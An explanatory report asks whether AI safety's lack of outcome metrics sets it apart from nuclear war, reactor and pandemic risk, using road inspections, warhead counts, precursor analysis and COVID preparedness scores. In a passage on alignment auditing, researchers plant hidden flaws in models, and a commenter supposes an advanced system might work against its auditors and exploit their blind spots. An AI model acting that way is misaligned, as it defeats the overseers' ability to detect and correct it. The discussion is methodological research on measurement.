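# Whether AI safety's lack of outcome metrics differs in kind from other catastrophic-risk fields

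## What would an outcome metric for a catastrophe be?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many people in it worry most about catastrophes, such as a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help or AI systems escaping human control. No such catastrophe has happened, and nobody can count the ones that safety work has prevented. Some people conclude that those working in AI safety cannot tell whether they are making progress, and that this sets the field apart from other work on large dangers. Others answer that specialists in nuclear war, pandemics and climate change cannot observe the worst outcomes in their fields either, and manage by measuring other things.

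Judging between them takes a little vocabulary. Road safety is a good place to learn it, because governments count the harm there every year.

### Deaths, brakes and budgets

An outcome metric is a count or rate of the harm itself, such as the number of road deaths. In 2025, 1,538 people died on the roads of Great Britain, 4% fewer than in 2024, according to official statistics reported by TRL (2026), a British transport research company. But the official count of deaths and serious injuries combined rose to 29,918, so whether the roads got safer depends on which harm is measured.

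A state measure describes a condition of the world, or of a system, on which the harm depends, such as the state of the brakes on the nation's cars. An input measure describes what goes into causing or preventing the harm, such as the annual budget for vehicle inspections. Road safety officials use a similar hierarchy. The European Commission's *Results*, a guide to setting road safety targets, lists "final outcomes" such as deaths, then "intermediate outcomes" such as average speeds and seat-belt wearing, then "outputs" such as the number of police operations against speeding. Those outputs are input measures in the sense used here, like the inspection budget.

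An input or state measure becomes a proxy when people use it in place of an outcome metric. Its validity is how closely it tracks the outcome it stands in for. SaferAfrica (2016), a road safety project, suggested gauging this directly by measuring how much accident risk changes when the indicator changes.

Fixing defects in cars, such as worn brakes, may not reduce accidents. Norway introduced a large programme of periodic car inspections after 1995, and *Effects on accidents of periodic motor vehicle inspection in Norway* compared the inspection records with accident data from a major insurer. Cars with technical defects had more accidents before inspection. Inspections sharply reduced the number of defects, but the study found no effect on the accident rate. It suggests two possible reasons. Owners may adapt their driving to the condition of the car, for example by driving faster when the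 brakes are good. Owners who neglect their cars may also be worse drivers, whatever the state of the brakes.

An experiment points the same way. In *An experimental evaluation of the effects of periodic motor vehicle inspection*, researchers assigned 204,000 cars at random to three groups. Inspectors saw 46,000 of the cars every year for three years, another 46,000 once, and the remaining 112,000 never. Over four years the researchers found no difference in accident rates, although the inspected cars were in better condition. (The abstract ends by denying an effect on condition as well, which contradicts its own earlier line. On accidents it is consistent.)

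For lorries, though, inspections look like a decent proxy. *Effects on accidents of technical inspections of heavy goods vehicles in Norway* (2023) found that accidents fell when the number of inspections rose, and increased when there were fewer inspections. Researchers could tell that inspections track accidents for lorries but not for cars only because there were plenty of accidents to count.

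Tail risk is the probability of the rare worst outcomes, and it is most of what people care about in fields where they argue about catastrophe. A change in the total number of deaths can be a poor guide to it. Most road deaths come from crashes that kill one or two people, so a 4% fall in the total is almost no evidence about the chance of a fire in a crowded tunnel.

### Where the claim comes from

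The disputed claim is roughly that work on AI risk has no outcome metric, so nobody can judge its progress or its tractability (how far extra effort would reduce the risk) as they can in other fields. The claim tends to come up when donors compare causes.

In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2023, Eevee (2023) asked why nobody rates projects to protect the long-term future the way GiveWell rates global health charities. A commenter, CEvans, replied that such work has "no concrete feedback loops" and that nobody can be objective about how much a given charity has reduced the risk of human extinction.

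Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics, thought this claim was much too strong. He agreed that averting extinction gives no feedback, but said that projects have earlier steps that do. His team can soon find out, for example, how much of a virus should show up in sequencing data if a certain fraction of people carry it, and whether its methods can rediscover a known pathogen without searching for it specifically.

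CEvans conceded that biosecurity perhaps has "an unusually clear paradigm" compared with work such as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. But good detection is still several proxies removed from fewer catastrophes. Connecting the two requires knowing how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from an existing pathogen, whether a slightly better detector would catch a threat that others would miss, how much early warning reduces the danger, and how large the danger was to begin with. Nobody in the thread had feedback on those questions. So Kaufman does have better feedback than AI alignment researchers on his immediate results, but nothing in the exchange shows that he has better feedback on whether his work prevents catastrophes.

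Another commenter, Thomas Larsen, wanted rough numbers anyway and gave two examples in "microdooms". A microdoom is a one-in-a-million cut in the probability of an AI catastrophe. The first example is a campaign for a law on the largest AI training runs. If the campaign has a 4% chance of success, and the law would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, the campaign is worth 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms. The second is a year of research by an average trainee in alignment. If 3,000 person-years of work have solved 1% of the problem, and solving it is half of what survival requires, the year is worth 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or a little under two microdooms. Larsen called both estimates terrible, though better than nothing. Only the 4% is based on any record of past events, namely how often proposed laws pass. The other inputs are judgements, and different judgements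 could change the results a lot.

The comparison with biosecurity came up again two years later in *Ajeya's Quick takes*. Ajeya (2025) put the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction or something about as bad) at 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, but still urged some generalists to move from AI to biosecurity. One reason was that biosecurity is neglected. Another was that it offers technical problems with "strong feedback loops", whereas theories of how AI work helps are "murky". Ajeya partly exempted technical AI research from this criticism, so the contrast is as much between engineering and politics as between AI and biosecurity. David Thorstad replied that there is little evidence for existential risk from biology. Showing that a pathogen detector works would not address his objection, because he doubts the risk of the most extreme outcomes.

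Funders meanwhile report what they can count. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The post calls its dollar figures "a proxy" for finding promising opportunities, not for safety. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by an employee of the company that sells the forecasting tool, tries to get closer to results by predicting whether outsiders will take up a project's work. The tool estimated, for instance, that a full $1 million grant would raise one campaign's chance of getting 250 parliamentarians to sign its statements from 39% to 70%. The forecast doesn't cover whether the signatures would make anyone safer, and the post acknowledges that uptake and impact differ.

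In a counterpoint from inside the same large funder, lukeprog (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the funder's staff have learned for over a decade by watching what impact their AI grants did or didn't have. This feedback is presumably on intermediate outcomes, such as whether a research method spread or a policy passed. Grantmakers can use it to learn which teams produce results, but not how much those results lowered the tail risk.

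### A few AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Training compute is an input measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in FLOP (floating point operations). An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and its result is a state measure. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by a developer or regulator, that triggers stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers' safety frameworks as typically built from if-then commitments of this kind.

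### Three claims in one

The complaint about AI safety usually bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

The plainest claim is that AI safety has no outcome metric, and for catastrophes this is true. It is just as true of nuclear war, where decades without the event put only a loose upper limit on its probability, so the claim alone cannot set AI apart. A narrower version concerns ordinary accidents. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that AI systems now work in settings such as emergency response and clinical triage, where "no historical accident record" exists from which to derive an acceptable failure rate. But such records accumulate as the systems are used and accidents occur.

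A second claim, which evidence can bear on, is that AI safety has worse proxies than other fields. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts AI with climate science, which has defined quantities to measure, such as temperatures and sea levels, whereas an AI disaster is hard even to describe in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against criteria fixed beforehand, while many AI organisations ask only how much risk a model adds to a baseline they choose. The tests are also crude. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely mainly or wholly on pass–fail rates.

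*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that AI assessments often fall short on internal validity (whether the test measures ability or just skill at taking the test), external validity (whether the result carries over to real use) and construct validity (whether a score for "deception" measures deception). It treats these problems as an open research area, which implies that better research could reduce them.

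The strongest claim is that nobody can make AI's proxies good. Part of the argument for it appears in the comments on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, a post that proposes a progress metric for auditing, the search for hidden flaws in a model. Researchers deliberately plant a flaw in a model, then score auditing methods by how often AI agents find it. One critic replied that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they lead people astray. The post's author agreed but denied that this metric was a bad one. Another commenter argued that even an audit that found the planted flaw every time would give little assurance about a new model, since researchers may not know what they are measuring, and an advanced system might work against them and exploit the blind spots they have left. That commenter tied the doubt to the lack of a solid science of how neural networks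 work. The doubt is therefore about present methods, and showing that no future science could remove it would take a further argument.

Which claim is right affects whether a funder should pay for better measurement. If AI safety only lacks an outcome metric, it is like other catastrophic-risk fields. If its proxies are also worse than theirs, better measurement may be one of the best things to fund. But if nobody can ever make those proxies good, money spent on measurement is wasted, and may do harm by giving people confidence in a number that means little.

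### Kind and degree

A gap is a difference in degree if more data, time or effort could close it, and a difference in kind if they could not. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, provisional results 2025* (2026) estimated 1,556 deaths for the year, and the final count was 1,538, so waiting closed that gap. Waiting will never produce a count of the people who would have died in 2025 had nobody invented the seat belt. Researchers can only estimate that number, because the year happened only once, with seat belts.

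Every field that tries to prevent something faces that last problem, so it cannot set AI safety apart. A difference in kind would have to be a gap that only AI safety has and that no effort could close. Four tests help to look for such a gap.

1. Can smaller events check the proxy? Seat-belt wearing passes, because thousands of crashes a year show whether belted passengers fare better. A rating of how a dam would stand up to a flood far larger than any on record fails if lesser floods never strain the parts that would give way.
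2. Does a tested causal model link the proxy to the catastrophe? Brake force passes as a proxy for stopping distance, because engineers can predict the distance and then measure it on a track. The count of defects in Norwegian cars fails as a proxy for accidents, because the obvious model predicted a fall in accidents that never came.
3. Does the link stay stable? The link between lorry inspections and accidents passes, since researchers found it in 1985–1997 and again in 2008–2020. A count of drunk drivers would fail on roads where most cars had come to drive themselves.
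4. Does the measured thing react to measurement? A worn brake pad passes, because it stays just as worn when a mechanic looks at it. Speed at a visible camera fails, because drivers slow down for the camera and speed up after it.

Proxies pass these tests to varying degrees. The lorry link held across both periods, but inspections had a larger effect in the later one, so anyone relying on the old figures would have been right about the direction of the effect but wrong about its size. The tests also depend on one another. Norway discovered that its causal model of car defects was wrong only because it could check the model against ordinary accidents. People in a field without smaller events could use an equally wrong model for decades without finding out. This danger exists for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as much as for AI, and the same four tests apply to the proxies in each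 field.

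## What do nuclear specialists measure when there has been no nuclear war?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Those 81 years are almost all the outcome data available for estimating how likely another nuclear war is, or whether a treaty has made one less likely, and they support only limited conclusions.

### What 81 quiet years can show

If the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year, p, then the chance of getting through 81 years without one is (1 − p)^81. If p were 10%, that would be about 1 in 5,000, so the record all but rules out a risk that high. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p that would give 81 years without a war only one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^81 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6% a year.

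This bound is loose. A risk of 3.6% a year would mean a more than 97% chance of at least one nuclear war in the next century, but we would also expect 81 years without nuclear war if the yearly risk were one in a million.

Nobody can judge a policy against nuclear war by its outcome, even if the policy greatly reduces the risk. If a treaty halved the risk from 1% a year to 0.5%, as its backers might claim, the chance of at least one war in a century would fall from 63% to 39%. But someone who began with even odds that the treaty had worked would need about 595 years without a war to reach odds of 20 to 1, because each such year multiplies the odds by only 0.995 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.005. Even a nuclear war would not settle the question, because a war in any given year is only twice as likely at 1% as at 0.5%.

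The assumption of a constant risk is also wrong, and dropping it makes the risk harder to estimate. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, considered counting the Second World War as one nuclear war in 72 years, an annual rate of 1 in 72. They rejected the figure as a guide to the present. In 1945 only one country had the bomb, so it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. The risk has since risen and fallen with crises such as the one in Ukraine, and several incidents might have led to war. Researchers can also only observe a history in which no war ended civilisation, which makes the past seem safer than it was, although they dispute by how much.

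### Counting warheads

Specialists count nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine countries held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Military stockpiles contained 9,745 of them, and most of the others were retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all Russian or American.

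These are state measures, and the long trend looks encouraging. The world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally from the Federation of American Scientists. It has fallen by more than four fifths since then, mostly in the 1990s. But the total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use grew by roughly 130 during 2025. Whether arsenals are growing or shrinking therefore depends on which warheads are counted.

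The counts also involve a lot of guesswork. Most nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about their stockpiles, so outsiders rely on sightings of missiles and bases and on estimates of how much plutonium and enriched uranium each country has made. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda think it is closer to 4,400, a difference larger than India's whole arsenal. They also estimate that deployed warheads rose by about 100 in 2025, but part of that increase reflects a revised estimate of Russian deployments and isn't evidence that Russia deployed more that year.

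Treaty inspections used to make part of the count much more reliable. New START, an agreement between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (roughly, those meant for long-range use) and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The treaty expired in February 2026. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reported that the treaty's inspections and twice-yearly data exchanges had also ended.

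The New START treaty entitled the United States and Russia to information about each other's nuclear forces until February 2026, but most of it had stopped years earlier. Inspections halted in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty over American support for Ukraine. It stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry (the signals a missile transmits during a test flight), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States then withheld its own data and refused to admit Russian inspectors, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. When the treaty expired in February 2026, its legal cap ended, along with any duty to resume inspections.

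The United States and Russia can still monitor each other with satellites and other intelligence tools. American officials used them to conclude that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Inspectors on the ground could have reduced that uncertainty by counting warheads. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for the two countries to cooperate on satellite monitoring, which could verify launchers and track bombers without putting inspectors on each other's soil.

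Other governments are disclosing less too. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing its figures, and France followed in early 2026. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, with nuclear arms high on the agenda. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but reached no agreement on weapons.

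The best-known gauge of nuclear danger is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets by expert judgement rather than from a count, with midnight standing for catastrophe. In 2026 it stands at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, according to *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*, a page on a military statistics website. The experts now also weigh climate change and new technologies, so a change in the setting need not reflect nuclear danger. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, groups the clock with a survey of experts and a range of analysts' estimates that differ widely. He questions the validity of all of them because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis. The clock's seconds also do not correspond to any probability, so no event could show that a setting had been wrong.

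### Why fewer warheads need not mean less risk

Specialists could in principle count warheads correctly, but it is hard to infer the chance of war from their number. In a 1958 paper, the strategist Thomas Schelling worried that America might become less safe if its forces could destroy Soviet ones on the ground. Each side might think it would do better by striking first, and fear that the other was thinking the same. In a crisis, that fear could start a war that neither wanted. According to the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), Schelling's paper established the idea that strategists came to call first-strike stability. A balance of forces is stable if neither side gains by striking first, because enough of the victim's weapons would survive to hit back.

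An invented example shows how the incentive to strike first can grow even as the number of warheads falls. Two countries each keep 1,000 missiles in silos, with one warhead on each missile, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. Neither country can disarm the other, since that would take 2,000 warheads and each has 1,000. They then sign a treaty that cuts both arsenals by half, and each puts its remaining 500 warheads on only 50 missiles, ten to a missile. An attacker can now destroy all 50 enemy silos with 100 warheads by firing ten missiles and keeping 40 in reserve, so both sides have a strong reason to shoot first.

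If a country moves warheads from silos to submarines, which are harder for an enemy to find, its warhead count stays the same but the enemy has less reason to strike first.

Specialists can count the warheads on high alert, but nobody knows for certain whether a higher number is good or bad. Baum and colleagues note that many people believe high alert strengthens deterrence, which would make a deliberate attack less likely. It also makes an accidental launch more likely. Whether taking missiles off alert would reduce the total risk depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured that.

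A low count of deployed weapons can also rise. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load up to 800 weapons onto its bombers, hundreds of them within days or weeks, and add perhaps 400 or 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia also has spare room on its missiles. If both countries used all their spare capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation thinks this is highly unlikely.

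The warhead count is a fair guide to how much destruction a war could cause, since a country with 60 warheads cannot destroy as many cities as a country with 4,000, but it doesn't show how likely a war is. First-strike stability is more relevant to likelihood, but it covers only a deliberate decision to attack during a crisis and leaves out wars that start because of a faulty radar or a misread military exercise. Nobody has been able to test the theory against events in the way the Norwegian researchers tested car inspections.

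### From near misses to a probability

Nuclear specialists can study precursors, or near misses, which are events that complete some of the steps towards a catastrophe but not all of them. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, compiled 60 historical incidents that may have threatened to become nuclear war, including the Second World War, which did become one. They used these incidents to help build a model of how a nuclear war could start.

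The model has 14 scenarios on two main branches. On the first, a state feels gravely threatened and chooses to strike first, knowing that nobody has fired a nuclear weapon at it. This branch has six scenarios because escalation can be intentional or inadvertent from each of three starting points: a crisis without fighting, a conventional war in which a nuclear-armed state is a main belligerent, or a proxy war. On the second branch, a state wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack and launches what it takes to be a retaliation. Its eight scenarios are grouped by the cause of the mistake, such as a technical glitch, a military exercise or a terrorist's bomb. In 1995, for instance, Russian forces took a scientific rocket launched from Norway for a possible nuclear missile.

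Baum and colleagues write the yearly rate of nuclear war as a sum over the two branches:

λ(war) = λ(threat) × P(strike | threat) + λ(false belief) × P(strike | false belief)

Each λ is the yearly rate of a type of event, and each P is the chance that such an event leads to a nuclear strike. The formula is appealing because threats and false alarms happen often enough to count, so historical records can help estimate their rates even if they can't be used to estimate the overall risk directly.

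Baum and colleagues describe an older calculation that could draw on historical data for only some of its steps. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated the risk that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to a full-scale war between Russia and the United States. From the historical record, he judged that events that could set off such a crisis occur at a rate of 0.06 a year and that a third of them do so, which gives 0.06 × 0.33, or about one crisis every 50 years. He had no historical data on how often such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or how often that use leads to total war, because neither has happened. He assumed a chance of between 10% and 50% for each. Multiplying these figures together gives a yearly risk of between 0.02% and 0.5%.

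The top of this range is 25 times the bottom, and all of the spread comes from the two steps without data. Baum and colleagues point out that the first two numbers should also have been ranges, because Hellman had found only three possible initiating events, one of which became a crisis. He might have found one or five if history had gone a little differently.

False alarms can be analyzed in the same way. In a 2013 model by Barrett and others, an American alarm can lead to a series of emergency conferences in which officers first discuss the sensor data, then assess the threat, and finally brief the president, who may decide to launch. In principle, analysts can count how many alarms get past the early conferences, but they cannot measure how often a president briefed this way would launch by mistake, because none has launched.

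Baum and colleagues did not estimate the probability of nuclear war because, they wrote, doing so would take considerable guesswork and the answer would probably be quite mistaken. Turning 60 incidents into a probability requires judging how close each came to war, and experts disagree even about the famous ones.

During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships cornered a Soviet submarine and dropped depth charges to make it surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it or refused his consent. Scouras calls this perhaps the most serious incident of its kind. In other accounts, cited by Baum and colleagues, Arkhipov calmed an angry captain, but the submarine never came close to firing. Hellman's third step deserves a high number if only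 Arkhipov's objection prevented the use of a nuclear weapon, but if the other accounts are right, the incident barely belongs on the list. Specialists disagree in the same way about other incidents. Lewis and others argued in 2014 that many had come quite close to nuclear war, while Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since 1945 had.

The list of near misses is also incomplete, and nobody can correct for what is missing. The torpedo incident became public only in 2002, so an analyst counting near misses in 1990 would have left out what may be the worst one. Some states are presumably keeping others secret now. New ones still occur in public. In March 2022, a malfunction during maintenance sent an Indian missile into Pakistan.

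### What the National Academies concluded

In 2019 Congress ordered a study of how analysts assess the risk of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined what the available methods could do but did not try to estimate the risk itself. Its main findings resemble those described earlier in this report.

There is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the only uses of nuclear weapons in war, offer limited information about the likelihood or consequences of a modern one. Analysts know a lot about some physical effects, such as immediate deaths and injuries, partly because governments have tested so many nuclear weapons. They know much less about fires in modern cities, nuclear winter, or what would happen to societies afterwards.

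Expert opinion is often the only evidence available. The National Academies accept that analysts can collect it in better and worse ways, and can borrow good practice from other fields. But they warn that users of the results need to know where the opinions came from and what biases the experts may have. Careful collection also doesn't make up for the experts' lack of feedback.

The committee's third difficulty, that a nuclear adversary is intelligent and adapts, matters most for the comparison with other fields. The risk depends on what each side wants, what it believes about the other, and how it would respond to a change in the other's forces. Strengthening a dam does not make it more dangerous, but a rival state might well respond to a new missile defence by building more missiles. A model that held the rival's behaviour fixed would then give the wrong answer, perhaps even about whether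 the defence raises or lowers the risk.

The committee still recommended risk analysis for narrower problems, such as estimating how likely a given detector at a border crossing is to detect a given amount of radiation, but it doubted that a single figure for the overall risk would be useful. Officials can test a detector, but to assess the risk of nuclear war as a whole, they mostly have to reason about how people think. A follow-up, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), lists the methods that American agencies told the committee they use. For strategy, these are mostly intelligence-based assessments, war games, and attempts to work out how an adversary would weigh a decision.

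### Reactors have better near misses

Engineers at nuclear power stations also try to prevent a rare disaster, the core melt, in which the fuel overheats until it melts and may release radioactive material. In the 1970s, analysts developed formal methods for estimating this risk, known as probabilistic risk assessment, which have since spread to many other engineered systems and to some AI risk models. Much like Hellman's calculation, the approach breaks the disaster into steps and multiplies their probabilities, but the two differ in how much is known about each step.

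The analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and splits at each safety system according to whether that system works. Here is a path with three steps and purely illustrative numbers. A plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years, a rate of 0.05 a year. Its emergency diesel generators fail to take over one time in 1,000. Its staff then fail to restore power before the core overheats one time in 10. The path therefore leads to core damage at a rate of

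0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 a year,

or once in 200,000 years of operation. A real assessment adds up a great many such paths. No one has to wait 200,000 years to check the inputs, because power cuts are common and plants regularly test their generators to see if they start.

The multiplication understates the risk if the analyst overlooks something that causes two failures at once. Suppose one power cut in 100 comes from a flood that also disables the generators. Their chance of failing after a power cut then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and core damage on this path becomes eleven times as likely, or about once in 18,000 years. The generators' test records would not show this risk, because operators don't test them under water.

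Near misses can expose some of these errors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme scores events at American plants. Its analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining failures needed for core damage would also have occurred. In the illustrative plant, an outage in which the generators started would score 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. An outage in which they failed but the staff restored power in time would score 1 in 10, even though it caused no harm. The regulator generally counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand.

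Workers found one significant precursor in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The regulator put the chance of core damage at roughly 6 in 1,000. Engineers can argue about that figure, but their argument is about how much pressure a piece of metal can bear, which they can test on similar metal. Historians cannot run a comparable test in Savitsky's case.

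Reactors have also had disasters, so specialists can compare predictions with outcomes. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the regulator published in 1975, estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one melt. Large power reactors have had five: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Partial melts in smaller early reactors would add a few more.

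It makes more sense to count three accidents than five, because the three melts at Fukushima had a common cause. Counting five would make the error look like at least a factor of five. If accidents happened independently at the predicted rate, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more by now. The study also covered American designs, whereas Chernobyl was a very different Soviet one. So the prediction was probably too optimistic, though not wildly so, since a hundredfold error would have meant something like a hundred accidents. Fukushima suggests where some of the optimism came from. An earthquake cut off the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

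Five core melts are too few to judge safety policy by outcomes. Distinguishing a rate of one melt per 10,000 reactor-years from one per 20,000, at odds of 20 to 1, would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt. With today's fleet of a little over 400 reactors, that would take well over a century. In this respect, reactor engineers are hardly better off than people who work on nuclear war. Their advantage comes from data on less serious failures, such as a generator that doesn't start or a hole in a reactor's lid.

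### Nuclear war and reactors on the four tests

Smaller events let researchers check only the first steps toward nuclear war. Crises and false alarms show how often dangerous situations arise, but nobody has seen two nuclear-armed states go from the first use of a nuclear weapon to a full exchange, and historians disagree about how close the known incidents came to nuclear war. Physicists have tested their account of what a warhead does to a building, but the more important accounts of what makes a leader launch one and how warhead numbers affect the chance of war remain untested.

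There is little reason to expect that link to stay stable either. Strategists developed much of their theory for two superpowers, but nine states now have nuclear weapons, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Nuclear war does worst on the last test, because what specialists measure belongs to governments that know who is counting and why. Russia stopped sharing its treaty data to put pressure on Washington. Russia and the United States both took warheads off missiles to meet the New START limit, but kept the means to put them back.

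Reactors pass the first test because they have a long record of component failures and precursors, and even a few core meltdowns. They pass the causal model test with a qualification. Engineers have tested most of the pieces, but an event tree contains only the paths that somebody thought of, and the missing ones can account for most of the risk. The link between failures and meltdowns is fairly stable as long as the same plants operate in much the same way, although equipment ages and a new design starts with little history.

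As for the fourth test, a pump behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but the people who run it may behave differently. The owner of Davis-Besse persuaded the regulator to let it postpone the inspection that later revealed the hole.

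## Did pandemic preparedness scores predict what happened in COVID-19?

Shortly before the COVID-19 outbreak, pandemic specialists had scored almost every country on its readiness for an epidemic. In 2020 the same virus reached nearly all of those countries, so researchers could compare the scores with the deaths, a kind of test that nuclear strategists have never had.

### What the scores measure

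The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, developed it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a research company owned by The Economist's publisher. The 2021 edition has 171 questions in six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment". Risk environment covers the conditions a health service has to work in, such as political stability, inequality, and government effectiveness. Researchers answer the questions using public documents.

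The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Joint External Evaluation in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The process is voluntary. A country first assesses itself, and then an outside team evaluates it, according to MEDBOX's *Joint External Evaluation Open WHO*. In June 2025, 11 visiting experts spent a week in Vanuatu and agreed with local officials on scores for 19 areas, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities*. WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* reports that 116 countries had been through the process by May 2022.

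Both scores measure a country's state of preparedness by recording whether it has laboratories, trained epidemiologists and an emergency plan. Neither counts deaths. Using them as proxies for pandemic risk assumes that countries with more of these things will have fewer deaths.

### The best-prepared countries reported more deaths

The United States and Britain had the two highest scores in the 2019 index, and both did badly. In *Explaining covid-19 performance*, Fran Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021) compared the scores with reported COVID-19 death rates up to October 2020. They found a correlation of +0.35, on a scale from −1 to +1. If higher scores had predicted lower death rates, the correlation would have been negative.

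An analysis in Think Global Health, an online publication of the Council on Foreign Relations, had already found the same pattern six months into the pandemic. Countries with higher scores on either measure had higher death rates in the 50 days after their first death, even after adjusting for age. Vietnam, which was then containing the virus better than almost any other country, ranked 50th on the index and 59th on the Joint External Evaluation.

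Fran Baum's team suggested ten reasons for the failure. For instance, the index left out geography, though islands could close their borders. It also scored capacities but not whether leaders would use them. The United States had excellent training programmes for epidemiologists, but politicians stopped its disease control agency from acting on what epidemiologists knew.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either the share of people infected or the share of infected people who died. It covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and used estimates that corrected for unreported infections and deaths. Higher trust between people was associated with fewer infections. If that link is causal, which the study could not establish, raising trust in every country to at least Denmark's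 level would have cut global infections by about 40%.

### Counting the dead differently

Reported deaths are a bad metric for testing preparedness scores, because a country's preparedness affects how many deaths it reports. Countries without good laboratories often miss COVID-19 deaths. One survey of bodies in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official figures showed. Higher preparedness scores could therefore correlate with more reported deaths, even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

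In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this problem for 183 countries. They first replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes minus the number expected in normal times. Their figures for 2020 and 2021 came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). The correlation between index score and excess death rate was +0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

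Next they adjusted for age, since COVID-19 mostly killed old people and rich countries have more of them. For each country they calculated

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at each age × number of people of that age).

The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had if its people in each age group had died at the American rate. Suppose those rates were 2% for people over 70 and 0.1% for everyone else. A country with 1 million people over 70 and 9 million younger people would have 29,000 expected deaths. One with 200,000 people over 70 and 9.8 million younger people would have 13,800. If both lost 14,000 people, their crude death rates would be identical, but the ratio would be about 0.5 for the older country and about 1 for the younger one.

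With this ratio as the outcome, the correlation became −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. Squaring the correlation shows that the index accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. The risk environment category alone had a correlation of −0.59, or about 35% of the variation, and was a better predictor than any of the categories about laboratories, plans or hospitals. The United States ranked first in the overall index, but among the 57 high-income countries in the study it ranked 30th for risk environment and 41st on mortality.

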